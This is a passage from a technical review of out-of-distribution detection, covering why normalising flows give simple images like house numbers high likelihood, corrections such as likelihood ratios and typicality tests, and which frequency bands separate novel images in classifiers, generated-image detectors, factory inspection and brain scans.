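In Glow, house numbers (SVHN) had slightly less probable codes than familiar photographs (CIFAR-10), as they should, but the volume term outweighed this difference and gave them the higher likelihood overall. Nalisnick and colleagues then built a version whose volume term is the same for every image, and house numbers still had the higher likelihood. For this version, a second-order approximation predicts the wrong ranking from the data alone. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less. Summed over all pixels, its variances in the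 three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Moving pixels towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood of both datasets.

### Simple images are easy to predict

Low variance is one form of simplicity. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, then enlarged the results to the original size. The likelihood under Glow rose as the blocks grew, so removing fine detail was enough to make an image look more familiar. Across twelve datasets, images with smaller compressed files also tended to have higher likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10, with a correlation between file size and likelihood below −0.9.

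This can happen even if the model is perfect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average log-likelihood into two parts. If P is the distribution of familiar images, Q that of novel ones and p the model, then

$$\mathbb E_Q[\log p]-\mathbb E_P[\log p]=H(P)-H(Q)-D(Q\Vert p)+D(P\Vert p).$$

The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is, and the divergence D measures how badly the model fits it. Suppose familiar values follow a standard bell curve, which the model has learned exactly, and novel values follow a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence lowers the novel values' average log-likelihood by 1.808, but their lower entropy raises it by 2.303, so it is 0.495 higher than the familiar values' average.

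Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, ran the reverse experiment, adding random noise only to the house numbers. The AUROC approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 (two to three grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1), so a barely visible change in fine detail was enough to reverse the ranking.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain how coupling layers produce this sensitivity. Large values of s increase the volume term, but they also magnify x₂ + t and push the code away from the centre of the bell curve, unless t nearly cancels x₂. Each layer therefore learns to predict the pixels it changes from the pixels it copies. In the standard design, the two groups form a chessboard pattern, so every predicted pixel has known neighbours. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost any picture, so a flow trained on clothing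 can also predict handwritten digits well. Large patches of one colour are the easiest to predict.

One attempt to block this shortcut made layers predict one half of the image from the other. The first layer then encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. Restricting the capacity of the networks that compute s and t worked better. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing the higher likelihood, but one trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

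Flows have almost the opposite problem from classifiers, which lose fine detail. A flow keeps all of it, and this detail affects the likelihood so strongly that the subject of the picture hardly matters.

### A change of coordinates can reverse the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise the more basic objection that density depends on the coordinates, because it is probability per unit of volume. Suppose a quantity x between 0 and 1 has the density 2x, which makes values near 0 rare. We could record x² or x⁴ instead without losing any information. The new density is the old one divided by the derivative of the new quantity with respect to x.

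| Value of x | Density of x | Density of x² | Density of x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.62 |

A density threshold flags values near 0 when applied to x and values near 1 when applied to x⁴. It cannot rank values of x² because their density is constant. Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change can produce practically any ranking. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a familiar and a novel point without altering the overall distribution. Giving the codes a bell-curve distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that novel images have improbable codes.

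The argument assumes that an invertible change of description should not affect what counts as novel. Le Lan and Dinh answer the objection that pixels are a natural choice of coordinates by pointing out that pixel values depend on camera design and image processing. They also discuss a rival view, in which familiar and novel images never overlap. On that view, a perfect model would give novel images zero density, so the observed failures must be errors in the trained models. They answer that even slight noise makes every density positive. But a positive density can still be extremely small, so this answer does not show that a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own images.

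### Stretching affects densities and distances differently

Invertibility is a weaker property than a positive lower Lipschitz bound. The map from x to x⁴ is invertible for x ≥ 0, but it shrinks the distance between 0 and 0.1 to 0.0001, and it shrinks smaller distances near 0 by even larger factors. *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) derives Lipschitz bounds for coupling layers and their inverses. These bounds hold everywhere for layers that only shift part of the input, but only over a limited range of inputs for layers that also rescale that part. A flow can thus bring two images so close together that a distance score cannot distinguish them in practice.

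A lower bound limits this shrinking but does little to preserve density rankings. If a map keeps distances unchanged in one region and stretches them by 1% in another, a distance score changes by at most 1%. But for an image with 3,072 numbers, the density in the stretched region falls by a factor of 1.01³⁰⁷², or about 2 × 10¹³. Stretching the region around the house numbers by a factor of 2.1 would cancel the average gap in Glow's likelihoods.

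Kim and Yoon's main experiments used ResFlow, a flow made of residual blocks whose branches are weak enough to guarantee a lower bound on distances. Trained on CIFAR-10, ResFlow had a likelihood AUROC of 0.026 on SVHN, even worse than the coupling flows. Bi-Lipschitz features are therefore not enough for a density score to work.

Distance scores have a different weakness: they can ignore how widely each cluster spreads. Suppose familiar features form two equally common clusters, one around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and one around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The novel value 10.05 lies only 0.05 from a cluster centre, while the familiar value 2 lies 2 away, so distance from the nearest centre makes the familiar value look more novel. Density ranks them correctly, at 0.00007 for the novel value and 0.027 for the familiar one.

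A density model can also fail where a distance score would succeed. Kirichenko and colleagues consider any model with bounded density and any finite set of novel images. They prove that a second model exists that gives every training image the same density as the first but gives the novel images a density as high as we like. The two models fit the training images equally well, so maximum-likelihood training cannot distinguish them. The distance from a novel image to the nearest training image is the same under both.

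### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

One remedy is to divide the model's density by the density from a second, background model. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains the background model on randomly perturbed training images. With PixelCNN++, which is not a flow, trained on images of clothing, using the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.091 to 0.996.

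Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model. Their novelty score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x),$$

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as the training data, it rose only from 0.582 to 0.736.

Any ratio requires a guess about novel images. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) shows that the background and compression corrections both use a stand-in for the unknown distribution of novel data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also objects that, in practice, users must first discover the background statistics of their data and train a model of them.

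*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that needs no background model. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3072, or 55, units away from it. The test therefore flags images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. It cannot flag novel images with ordinary likelihoods, and it still depends on the choice of coordinates, because every image passes in coordinates that make the density uniform.

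Kim and Yoon compared these corrections on the same type of flow. The method in the last row does not use the flow. It scores each image by its highest cosine similarity to any training image, computed on features from a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet.

| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, novel SVHN | CIFAR-10, novel faces | Faces, novel CIFAR-10 | Digits, novel clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 |
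| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 |
| Feature similarity only | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every correction largely fixes the SVHN case but makes at least one other case worse. Feature similarity works far better, although it benefits from a large, varied set of labelled photographs that the flow never saw.

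Kim and Yoon's method adds more noise to images with lower feature similarity and then computes the flow's likelihood. It reached an AUROC of 0.992 on SVHN, slightly less than similarity alone. Feeding the flow the same kind of noise without the image gave 0.994, so the ranking came from the similarity, not the image. The flow did help when they replaced the real similarities with weak artificial ones. With SVHN as training data and CIFAR-10 as novel data, the AUROC then rose from 0.759 to 0.816.

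### Newer flows and flows on features

Better generative models have not removed the bias. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a modern continuous flow on CIFAR-10, and its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias in a related type of model. The bias also occurs outside photography: in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), completely flat stretches of brain recordings had the highest likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) reports correct rankings for eight of nine datasets, and the exception has low complexity. The problem rarely appears in tables of measurements, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*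 (2026).

Bomatter and colleagues test the code directly instead of using the likelihood. If an image is familiar, the 3,072 numbers in its code should look like independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic tests their distribution and another tests their power spectrum, because independent noise has no dominant frequencies. The detector uses whichever result is more unusual.

| Score (AUROC), training on CIFAR-10 | Novel SVHN | Novel faces |
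|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Complexity correction | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Test of the code | 0.946 | 0.671 |

The new test scores best in both columns, but 0.671 is still weak, and the test also flags familiar photographs with large plain backgrounds. The older corrections' scores also depend on the model. With faces as training data and house numbers as novel data, the complexity correction scored 0.077 here and 0.800 in Kim and Yoon's experiment.

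Researchers can also train the flow on a classifier's features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues used 1,792 features from an EfficientNet pretrained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as training data, RealNVP's AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 on SVHN and from 0.560 to more than 0.999 on faces. In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) reached 0.982 when separating ImageNet photographs from textures, after one pass of flow training.

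The choice of coordinates still matters for features. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible detector if novel data are uniformly distributed. But data uniform in one set of coordinates are generally not uniform in another.

Working with features also brings back the risk of collapse, so *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines density models on several pretrained extractors. In its experiments, leaving out one extractor at a time showed that each specialised in a different kind of change to the images.

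## Which frequency bands separate novel images from familiar ones

A novel image can differ from familiar ones in its overall shapes (low frequencies), its fine texture (high frequencies), or both. A guarantee about low frequencies helps a detector only if enough of the difference is in those frequencies, and experimental results conflict on how often this is true. In one study of photographs, the lowest frequencies separated novel images from familiar ones least. In another study, whether a detector recognised a generated picture depended largely on low frequencies.

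### Two cloths with the same shading

Suppose a camera inspects cloth under even light. The table shows one row of eight pixels from each of three pieces. Eight pixels can hold waves of up to 4 cycles. A network with a total stride of 4 divides that limit by 4, so its cutoff is 1 cycle.

| Cloth | Pixels | Distance from the familiar cloth | Distance up to 1 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11, 9, 11, 9, 11, 9, 11, 9 | 0 | 0 |
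| Different weave | 11, 11, 9, 9, 11, 11, 9, 9 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Familiar weave, half in shadow | 11, 9, 11, 9, 10, 8, 10, 8 | 2.00 | 1.93 |

The different weave is twice as far from the familiar cloth as the shadow is, but none of that distance is in the low band. For a residual block with L = 0.9, the valid bound from earlier, ‖Hd‖ − L‖d‖, guarantees that a distance of at least 1.93 − 1.80 = 0.13 survives for the shadow. For the weave, the bound is −3.6, which guarantees nothing. The original theorem, if it were true, would also guarantee nothing for the weave, because its bound is a tenth of the low-band distance, which is zero.

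A network may still tell the weaves apart. A filter that takes half the difference between each pixel and its right neighbour, followed by a ReLU and averaging, gives 0.5 for the familiar cloth and 0.25 for the different weave. But the network has to learn such a filter, and training on labels that don't depend on the weave doesn't favour learning one. Textile inspection can avoid this problem when the pattern is known in advance. *Image Anomalies* (2018), a review of detection methods, describes systems that remove the weave's frequencies and flag whatever remains. Here, removing the 4-cycle wave turns the familiar cloth a uniform grey and leaves the different weave unchanged.

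### Comparing features one ring at a time

In *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection*, Cheng, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested which frequencies separate real datasets. They divided each image's frequencies into rings, from coarse to fine, converted one ring at a time back into an image, and passed it through a trained feature extractor with fixed weights. They then compared the features of familiar images, from CIFAR-100, with those of novel ones.

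They repeated this for four training objectives: ordinary classification, SimCLR, SupCon and PALM. SimCLR trains a network to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar features, and SupCon does the same for all photographs of a class. PALM, which was designed for novelty detection, represents each class by several typical points in feature space.

The comparison used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two collections of points differ. If z and z′ are the features of two random familiar images, and w and w′ those of two random novel ones, then

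$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(z,z')+\mathbb E\,k(w,w')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(z,w).$$

The kernel k measures the similarity between two features, as in deep kernel learning, so the MMD is large when features are more similar to others in their own collection than to those in the other collection. In the table's examples, each image's feature is a single number and k = exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two features. The averages include each feature's similarity to itself.

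| Familiar features | Novel features | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0, 1 | 3, 4 | 1.53 |
| 0, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.09 |

In the second row, the collections have the same mean, but the MMD reflects their different spreads. The last row uses the values from the third row divided by ten. A threshold separates the two collections perfectly in both of these rows, but the MMD² falls from 1.53 to 0.09 because the kernel's width stays the same.

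For all four objectives and across the novel datasets, the discrepancy (MMD) was weakest for low-frequency rings and stronger for middle and high ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because familiar and novel photographs share much of their coarse structure. The extractor could also have lost coarse differences that the images contained. Computing the same discrepancy on the ring images before they enter the extractor would help distinguish these explanations. The scale of the features may also matter, because the kernel's width was the same for every ring. A ring whose features barely vary would have a low MMD even if a detector could use them to tell novel images from familiar ones.

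The main weakness of the experiment is that an image reduced to one ring is itself unfamiliar to the networks, since none had trained on such images. A high ring looks like faint outlines on grey, and the lowest like a smear of light and dark. The networks' responses to these images may not show how they use the same frequencies in a complete photograph.

Testing a frequency band alone can give a misleading result, even with a single ReLU. As shown earlier, a ReLU followed by averaging separates the stripes 1, −1, 1, −1 from plain grey at 0. If we add a brightness of 2 to both, the stripes become 3, 1, 3, 1 and average 2, the same as plain grey at 2. The unit therefore stops separating the two patterns once the coarse band is present alongside the fine one. Cheng and colleagues accept that the measurement does not establish a causal mechanism, and use it only to motivate changing what the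 network receives.

### Adding fine detail as a fourth channel

They add a fourth input channel to the usual red, green and blue. To compute it, they convert the image to greyscale, subtract a blurred copy and take the absolute value of the difference. They then rescale this map of fine detail and feed it into the first convolution alongside the colour channels. The training objective is still PALM's.

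Taking the absolute value, like applying a ReLU, can turn a fine difference into a coarse one, though the paper does not discuss this. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the residue of the familiar cloth alternates between 1 and −1, so its absolute value is 1 everywhere. The absolute value for the different weave is 0.5 everywhere. The fourth channels of the two cloths are therefore both uniform and differ only in brightness, and decimation preserves that difference. An improvement from this channel is consistent with the view that networks keep coarse differences best, because the channel records the strength of fine texture as a coarse signal.

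The novelty score was the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, which measures distance relative to how much familiar features vary in each direction. The table gives the percentage of novel images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The novel images are house numbers, textures, and photographs of scenes.

| Novel images | CIFAR-10, colours only | CIFAR-10, fourth channel | CIFAR-100, colours only | CIFAR-100, fourth channel |
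|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.34 | 1.36 | 3.03 | 3.76 |
| Places365 | 28.81 | 18.57 | 67.80 | 59.13 |
| LSUN | 1.11 | 5.17 | 10.58 | 12.86 |
| iSUN | 34.07 | 13.69 | 41.56 | 14.14 |
| Textures | 10.48 | 9.42 | 44.06 | 38.78 |
| Average | 14.96 | 9.64 | 33.41 | 25.73 |

The average falls on both datasets, although another method, DPL, has a lower average on CIFAR-10, at 8.61. Most of the gain comes from iSUN, while SVHN and LSUN get slightly worse. The iSUN gain may have little to do with what the scenes show. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* that resizing can significantly alter an image's high-frequency statistics, so a channel of fine detail could respond to how the photographs were prepared.

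On ImageNet-100, a larger benchmark with 100 kinds of object, the rate for textures fell from 17.02 to 1.41. For photographs from Places it rose from 41.22 to 52.03, the worst result of the six methods compared. Cheng and colleagues say this is because scenes require more global information. That can't be the whole explanation, because SUN also consists of scenes and its rate fell from 42.37 to 23.83.

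To test whether the fine detail itself was responsible, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with other contents in the fourth channel.

| Fourth channel | Average false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 33.41 |
| Zeros | 54.02 |
| Random values | 35.88 |
| Fine detail with its positions shuffled | 39.54 |
| Low frequencies | 28.03 |
| Fine detail | 25.73 |

A channel of low frequencies achieves 70% of the improvement, so most of the gain doesn't depend on fine detail. A fourth channel of zeros contributes nothing to the first convolution, so that network should perform like the three-channel one, apart from random variation between training runs, but its rate is 20.6 points higher. The three-channel network's standard deviation was 3.9 points in three repeated runs, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and some other difference in training or scoring may have affected this table.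 The 2.3-point difference between low frequencies and fine detail is therefore hard to interpret.

The benefit is also smaller in the repeated runs than in the main table. In the repeated runs, adding the fourth channel lowered the average false-positive rate from 31.3% to 26.4% but barely changed the AUROC, from 0.930 to 0.931. The channel probably helps at the strict threshold, but the evidence that high frequencies are the reason is weak.

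### Swapping bands between photographs and their copies

*Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva, 2026) tests detectors of generated images by exchanging frequencies between a photograph and a generated copy of it. Every test image therefore still looks like a complete photograph, and the network is never given isolated frequency bands.

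A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step. A deterministic version of this process can also be run backwards, adding noise to a real photograph, and then forwards again to regenerate it. Cozzolino and colleagues did this with 1,000 photographs and two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. When they stopped the backward run well before the image became pure noise, the regenerated copy looked almost identical to the original.

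Each detector was a large pretrained vision model with frozen weights and a linear classifier on top. The classifier was trained on 162,000 images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many real photographs. Its score moved towards "generated" as the backward run went further, well before the copies changed visibly, so the detector was responding to something other than the subject of the picture or obvious mistakes in it.

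The swap used copies that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made from photographs taken 40% of the way to pure noise, and included only copies that the detector recognised as generated. Some hybrids combined the photograph's low frequencies with the copy's high frequencies, and others did the reverse. The low frequencies largely determined the detector's decision. Replacing only the copy's frequencies between 0 and 0.05 with the photograph's was enough to change the decision from generated to real. In the reverse hybrids, the score rose as the cutoff increased to 0.25 and then stayed level. These results held for two versions of the vision model DINOv3 and for a different model, MetaCLIP 2.

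The levelling off may be partly due to resizing. The detectors shrink each 512-pixel image to 224 pixels, which removes everything above 0.22 cycles per pixel. If the cutoffs are also in cycles per pixel, swapping frequencies above 0.25 could not have changed the detectors' input. This doesn't affect the result at 0.05.

These findings differ from the earlier view that generated images are marked mainly by their high frequencies. *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), a survey, describes unusually strong high frequencies as the most representative trace of generated images in the frequency domain, and several detectors extract that band. Both views can be correct, because an image can contain traces in several bands and different detectors can use different ones. Compression and resizing remove fine traces, but the detectors built on pretrained models remained accurate under moderate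 amounts of both. When real photographs were passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the part that compresses and restores the image and leaves mainly high-frequency traces, the share these detectors recognised as real fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%.

The swap shows that coarse differences too small for people to notice can survive in the features of a large pretrained model, but not that a novelty detector would find them. The linear classifier's training data included generated images, so it could learn a direction in feature space that separates them from photographs. A detector trained only on familiar images has no such examples to learn from, and these differences may be tiny compared with the ordinary variation among photographs.

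### Scratches are mostly fine, brain lesions mostly coarse

Factory inspection is a similar case to the weave. In *Omni-frequency Channel-selection Representations for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to reconstruct images of flawless products. The networks should reconstruct a scratch or hole badly because their training images contained none. The researchers split each image into a blurred version and the remaining detail, and tested each band on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of five materials and ten kinds of object.

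| Bands used (AUROC) | Materials | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies only | 0.698 | 0.751 |
| High frequencies only | 0.852 | 0.813 |
| Both, processed separately | 0.736 | 0.754 |
| Both, exchanging information | 0.966 | 0.970 |

High frequencies alone work better than low frequencies alone, and their advantage is larger for materials such as carpet and leather than for objects. Low frequencies still do much better than guessing, but simply adding them to the high frequencies makes detection worse. The large gain in the last row comes from letting the two branches exchange information, so whether a dark patch counts as a defect may depend on the texture around it.

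These networks learn from pixels, so the results show which image frequencies contain the evidence, but not whether a classifier's features would keep it. *HarmoniAD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspection systems based on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, often miss fine details, while systems based on frequency filters are sensitive to noise. It therefore processes coarse and fine features separately. *MambaADv2* (2026) also divides its features into bands and finds that the low band best captures overall structure, while higher bands refine textures and edges.

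Brain scans show the opposite pattern. *FDP* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes lesions as smooth, even regions and tests whether they disappear when a filter removes low frequencies. Overlap between the filtered image and the lesion experts had marked was measured by the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The score fell below 0.1 once the filter's threshold reached 0.2 of the image width.

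The Dice score favours low frequencies, because a high-pass filter leaves outlines while the experts marked whole regions. For a square lesion of 20 × 20 pixels, a perfect outline one pixel wide covers 76 of the 400 pixels and scores 2 × 76/(76 + 400) = 0.32. In a second comparison, which avoids this bias, low-frequency coefficients were similar across healthy scans but varied much more across scans with lesions. High-frequency coefficients varied about equally in both groups.

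Li and colleagues then replaced each scan's low frequencies with a mixture of patterns learned from healthy brains. A generative model reconstructed a healthy-looking scan from the result, and the difference from the original marked the lesion. On tumour scans, this raised one detector's Dice score from 0.350 to 0.527.

No single band is an obvious choice for detecting photographs of new kinds of object. Liang and colleagues state that such images show no difference between bands, but didn't test the bands separately on them. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) argues that high frequencies carry the outlines of objects and low frequencies mostly the background. Viviers and colleagues define a change of subject in nearly the opposite way, as a change in low frequencies that preserves the relation between coarse structure and fine detail. A horse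 among photographs of cars differs in both outline and overall shape, so either band could reveal it.

### Noise, blur and fog

Changes in the camera or the weather alter how a subject appears without changing the subject itself. Viviers and colleagues proposed that fine detail is enough to detect most sensor faults. They trained a normalising flow to model the high-frequency part of CIFAR-10 images given the low-frequency part, and tested it on 19 simulated faults. They used both the likelihood and the length of its gradient, which measures how sharply the likelihood changes when the pixels change. Their combined score adds up how far each value lies above or below its average on familiar images.

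| Fault (AUROC) | Likelihood | Gradient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.997 |
| Blur | 0.162 | 0.774 | 0.738 |
| Fog | 0.190 | 0.725 | 0.685 |
| Changed contrast | 0.104 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| Changed brightness | 0.680 | 0.395 | 0.579 |
| Average of all 19 | 0.583 | 0.455 | 0.749 |

As with the flows described earlier, noise lowers the likelihood and blur raises it. The same band therefore contains evidence of both faults, but a test for low likelihood alone would miss the blur. The combined score largely corrects this.

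A low-frequency guarantee would cover these faults unevenly. Random noise has the same average power in every wave, so only about 6% of it falls in the low band of the CIFAR-10 network described earlier. Blur acts mainly on fine waves. Halving the contrast halves every wave except uniform brightness, so the change has the same spectrum as the picture and is mostly coarse. Halving the contrast also weakens fine detail, which explains how a flow trained on fine detail can detect it. A uniform change in brightness has almost no effect on fine detail, and the combined score for brightness is only 0.579.

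### How low is low?

The studies also put the boundary between coarse and fine detail at very different frequencies, which the table converts into cycles across the image. For the swap, the converted figure depends on whether the frequency scale ends at 0.5 or at 1. For the camera faults, the boundary is the frequency that the blur weakens by half.

| Low band | Image width in pixels | Upper limit in cycles |
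|---|---|---|
| Theorem, ResNet-50 | 224 | 3.5 |
| Theorem, CIFAR-10 network | 32 | 4 |
| Camera faults | 32 | about 6 |
| Swap that changed the decision | 512 | 26 or 13 |
| Brain scans, best setting | 256 | 26 |
| Factory defects | 256 | about 64 |

A CIFAR image can hold at most 16 cycles along each axis, so much of what Cheng and colleagues call high frequency would count as low frequency in the swapping experiment. The two results therefore conflict less than their wording suggests.

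The theorem's low band is far narrower than the bands that revealed generated images and lesions. When Li and colleagues varied how much of the spectrum they replaced, their Dice score was 0.395 for frequencies up to 2.6 cycles, 0.500 up to 13 and 0.527 up to 26. Most of the improvement came from frequencies above 2.6 cycles. In a network with a total stride of 32, the cutoff for a 256-pixel scan would be 4 cycles, so even a valid version of the theorem could leave much of a lesion outside the band it covers. Repeating the swap with a cutoff of about 4 cycles would test whether generated images differ from photographs within that band.

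## Which frequencies can be read from CLIP and DINO features

Several of the detectors described so far use features from large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2. These encoders only partly fit the account that networks lose fine detail and keep coarse structure. A linear function of their features can estimate how strong an image's fine detail is, which the account would not predict. CLIP also gives nearly the same features to some photographs that differ in coarse structure, such as the direction a dog is facing.

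### Small classifiers can use detail that people barely see

Early evidence against the account came from small convolutional networks. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 photographs at a radial frequency of 12 cycles. They showed eight test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly from the high frequencies alone but misclassified from the low frequencies, even though the low-frequency versions look almost identical to the originals.

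Eight selected images show that this can happen, but not how often. The same paper also reports how networks trained on only the low or only the high frequencies performed on complete photographs, where guessing gives 10% accuracy.

| Cutoff in cycles | Accuracy after training on low frequencies | Accuracy after training on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
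| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

The networks in the last column classified 94% to 99% of their own training images correctly, so they had learned to use fine detail. They failed on complete photographs, perhaps because these added coarse structure that was absent from the training images.

The training labels also influence which frequencies a network uses. After one pass through the data with correct labels, a network could classify about 40% of training images from frequencies up to 4 cycles. With randomly shuffled labels, it learned almost nothing from that band. Coarse structure no longer predicted the label, so the network had to memorise individual images.

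Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, divided the spectrum into bands whose Fourier coefficients had equal total size, so that no band would matter more just because it was stronger. They removed one band at a time and measured the fall in accuracy. The third and fourth of five bands mattered most on CIFAR-10, while the lower bands mattered most on larger ImageNet photographs of animals. The pattern varied little across architectures, and they suggest that "mid-frequency bias" describes it better than "high-frequency bias".

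### Estimating the strength of each band

Classification accuracy shows which frequencies a network uses for one task. *Beyond Compression* (June 2026) instead measures how much the features reveal about each frequency band. It examines two sizes of CLIP and one of DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and then repeatedly exchange information between the tokens. An extra summary token gathers information about the whole image.

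The experiment used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and another 10,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and left the encoders' weights unchanged. For each collection, it had three steps:

1. Convert each image to greyscale, fade out its edges, and compute the share of its power in each of 12 rings of frequencies, leaving out uniform brightness.
2. On 80% of the images, fit a linear regression that predicts each share from the features.
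3. On the remaining images, compute the correlation between the predicted and actual shares.

A correlation of 1 means the features predict a band's share perfectly, up to a change of scale. The table gives the average over the 12 bands for ImageNet.

| Encoder | Patch tokens at the input | Middle layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, large | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP, base | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
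| DINOv2, base | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Of the four stages, the middle layer is the one from which frequencies can be read best in all three encoders, and the same is true on COCO. The correlation falls by 17% to 27% between the middle layer and the last, with roughly the same drop in every band. This suggests that the later layers do not mainly discard fine detail, since that should have lowered the correlation most in the high bands.

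The low scores at the input are partly due to the method. At that stage, each token is a weighted sum of the pixels in its patch, and the experiment averages the tokens over all positions before fitting the regression, so the features describe only the average patch. Band power is also the same for an image and its photographic negative, but the averaged features reverse around their midpoint, so a linear formula that predicts more power for one predicts less for the other. The individual patch tokens may contain much more information than these scores suggest.

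### What the last step removes

CLIP's last step is a learned projection that makes image features comparable with caption features. In the large version it reduces 1,024 numbers to 768, and any such compression could lose something. *Beyond Compression* therefore compares it with 20 random projections to the same size. If α_k is the correlation for band k, the residual loss is

$$\frac{\alpha_k(\text{before})-\alpha_k(\text{after})}{\alpha_k(\text{before})}\;-\;\text{average relative loss under random projection}.$$

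For example, a fall from 0.60 to 0.54 is a relative loss of 10%. If random projections lose 8% on average, the residual loss is 0.02. For CLIP, the residual loss stayed within about 0.035 of zero in every band, so learning to match captions did not make this step more selective about frequency than a random projection. Caption training could still have made the earlier layers more selective, since they also learned from captions.

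DINOv2 has no such projection, so the comparison is between the average of its last-layer patch tokens and its summary token. The summary token's residual loss was about 0.22 at low to middle frequencies and about 0.10 at the highest, which is the opposite of the pattern in the simple account.

This result needs a different interpretation from CLIP's. DINOv2's summary token and the average of its patch tokens are equally long, so the baseline is a random rotation. Rotation doesn't change the predictions of the regression used here, which makes the baseline loss zero by construction. The summary token also isn't computed from the average, since both come from the same layer's outputs. Band strength was harder to read from the summary token than from the average. A detector may therefore retain more of this information by averaging the patch tokens than by using the summary token.

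High correlations in all 12 bands could arise even if the features did not encode each band separately. If every photograph followed a power law exactly, its exponent would determine all 12 shares, and a single feature that tracked the exponent could predict many of them well. A general measure of how busy an image is could do much the same. Testing whether the features can predict one band after accounting for the other 11 would show whether they encode anything specific to that band.

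### Strength without position

Band power also leaves out phase, so a photograph and its mirror image have the same power in every band. Features could therefore predict the power in all 12 bands perfectly without encoding whether a dog faces left or right.

*ResVision* (2026) tests whether a linear formula can reconstruct the waves themselves from the final tokens of the image encoder in a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images by passing their tokens to a language model. Each final token represents 32 × 32 pixels (3,072 colour values) with 2,048 numbers. The test measures the frequency at which the reconstruction explains only half of the variation.

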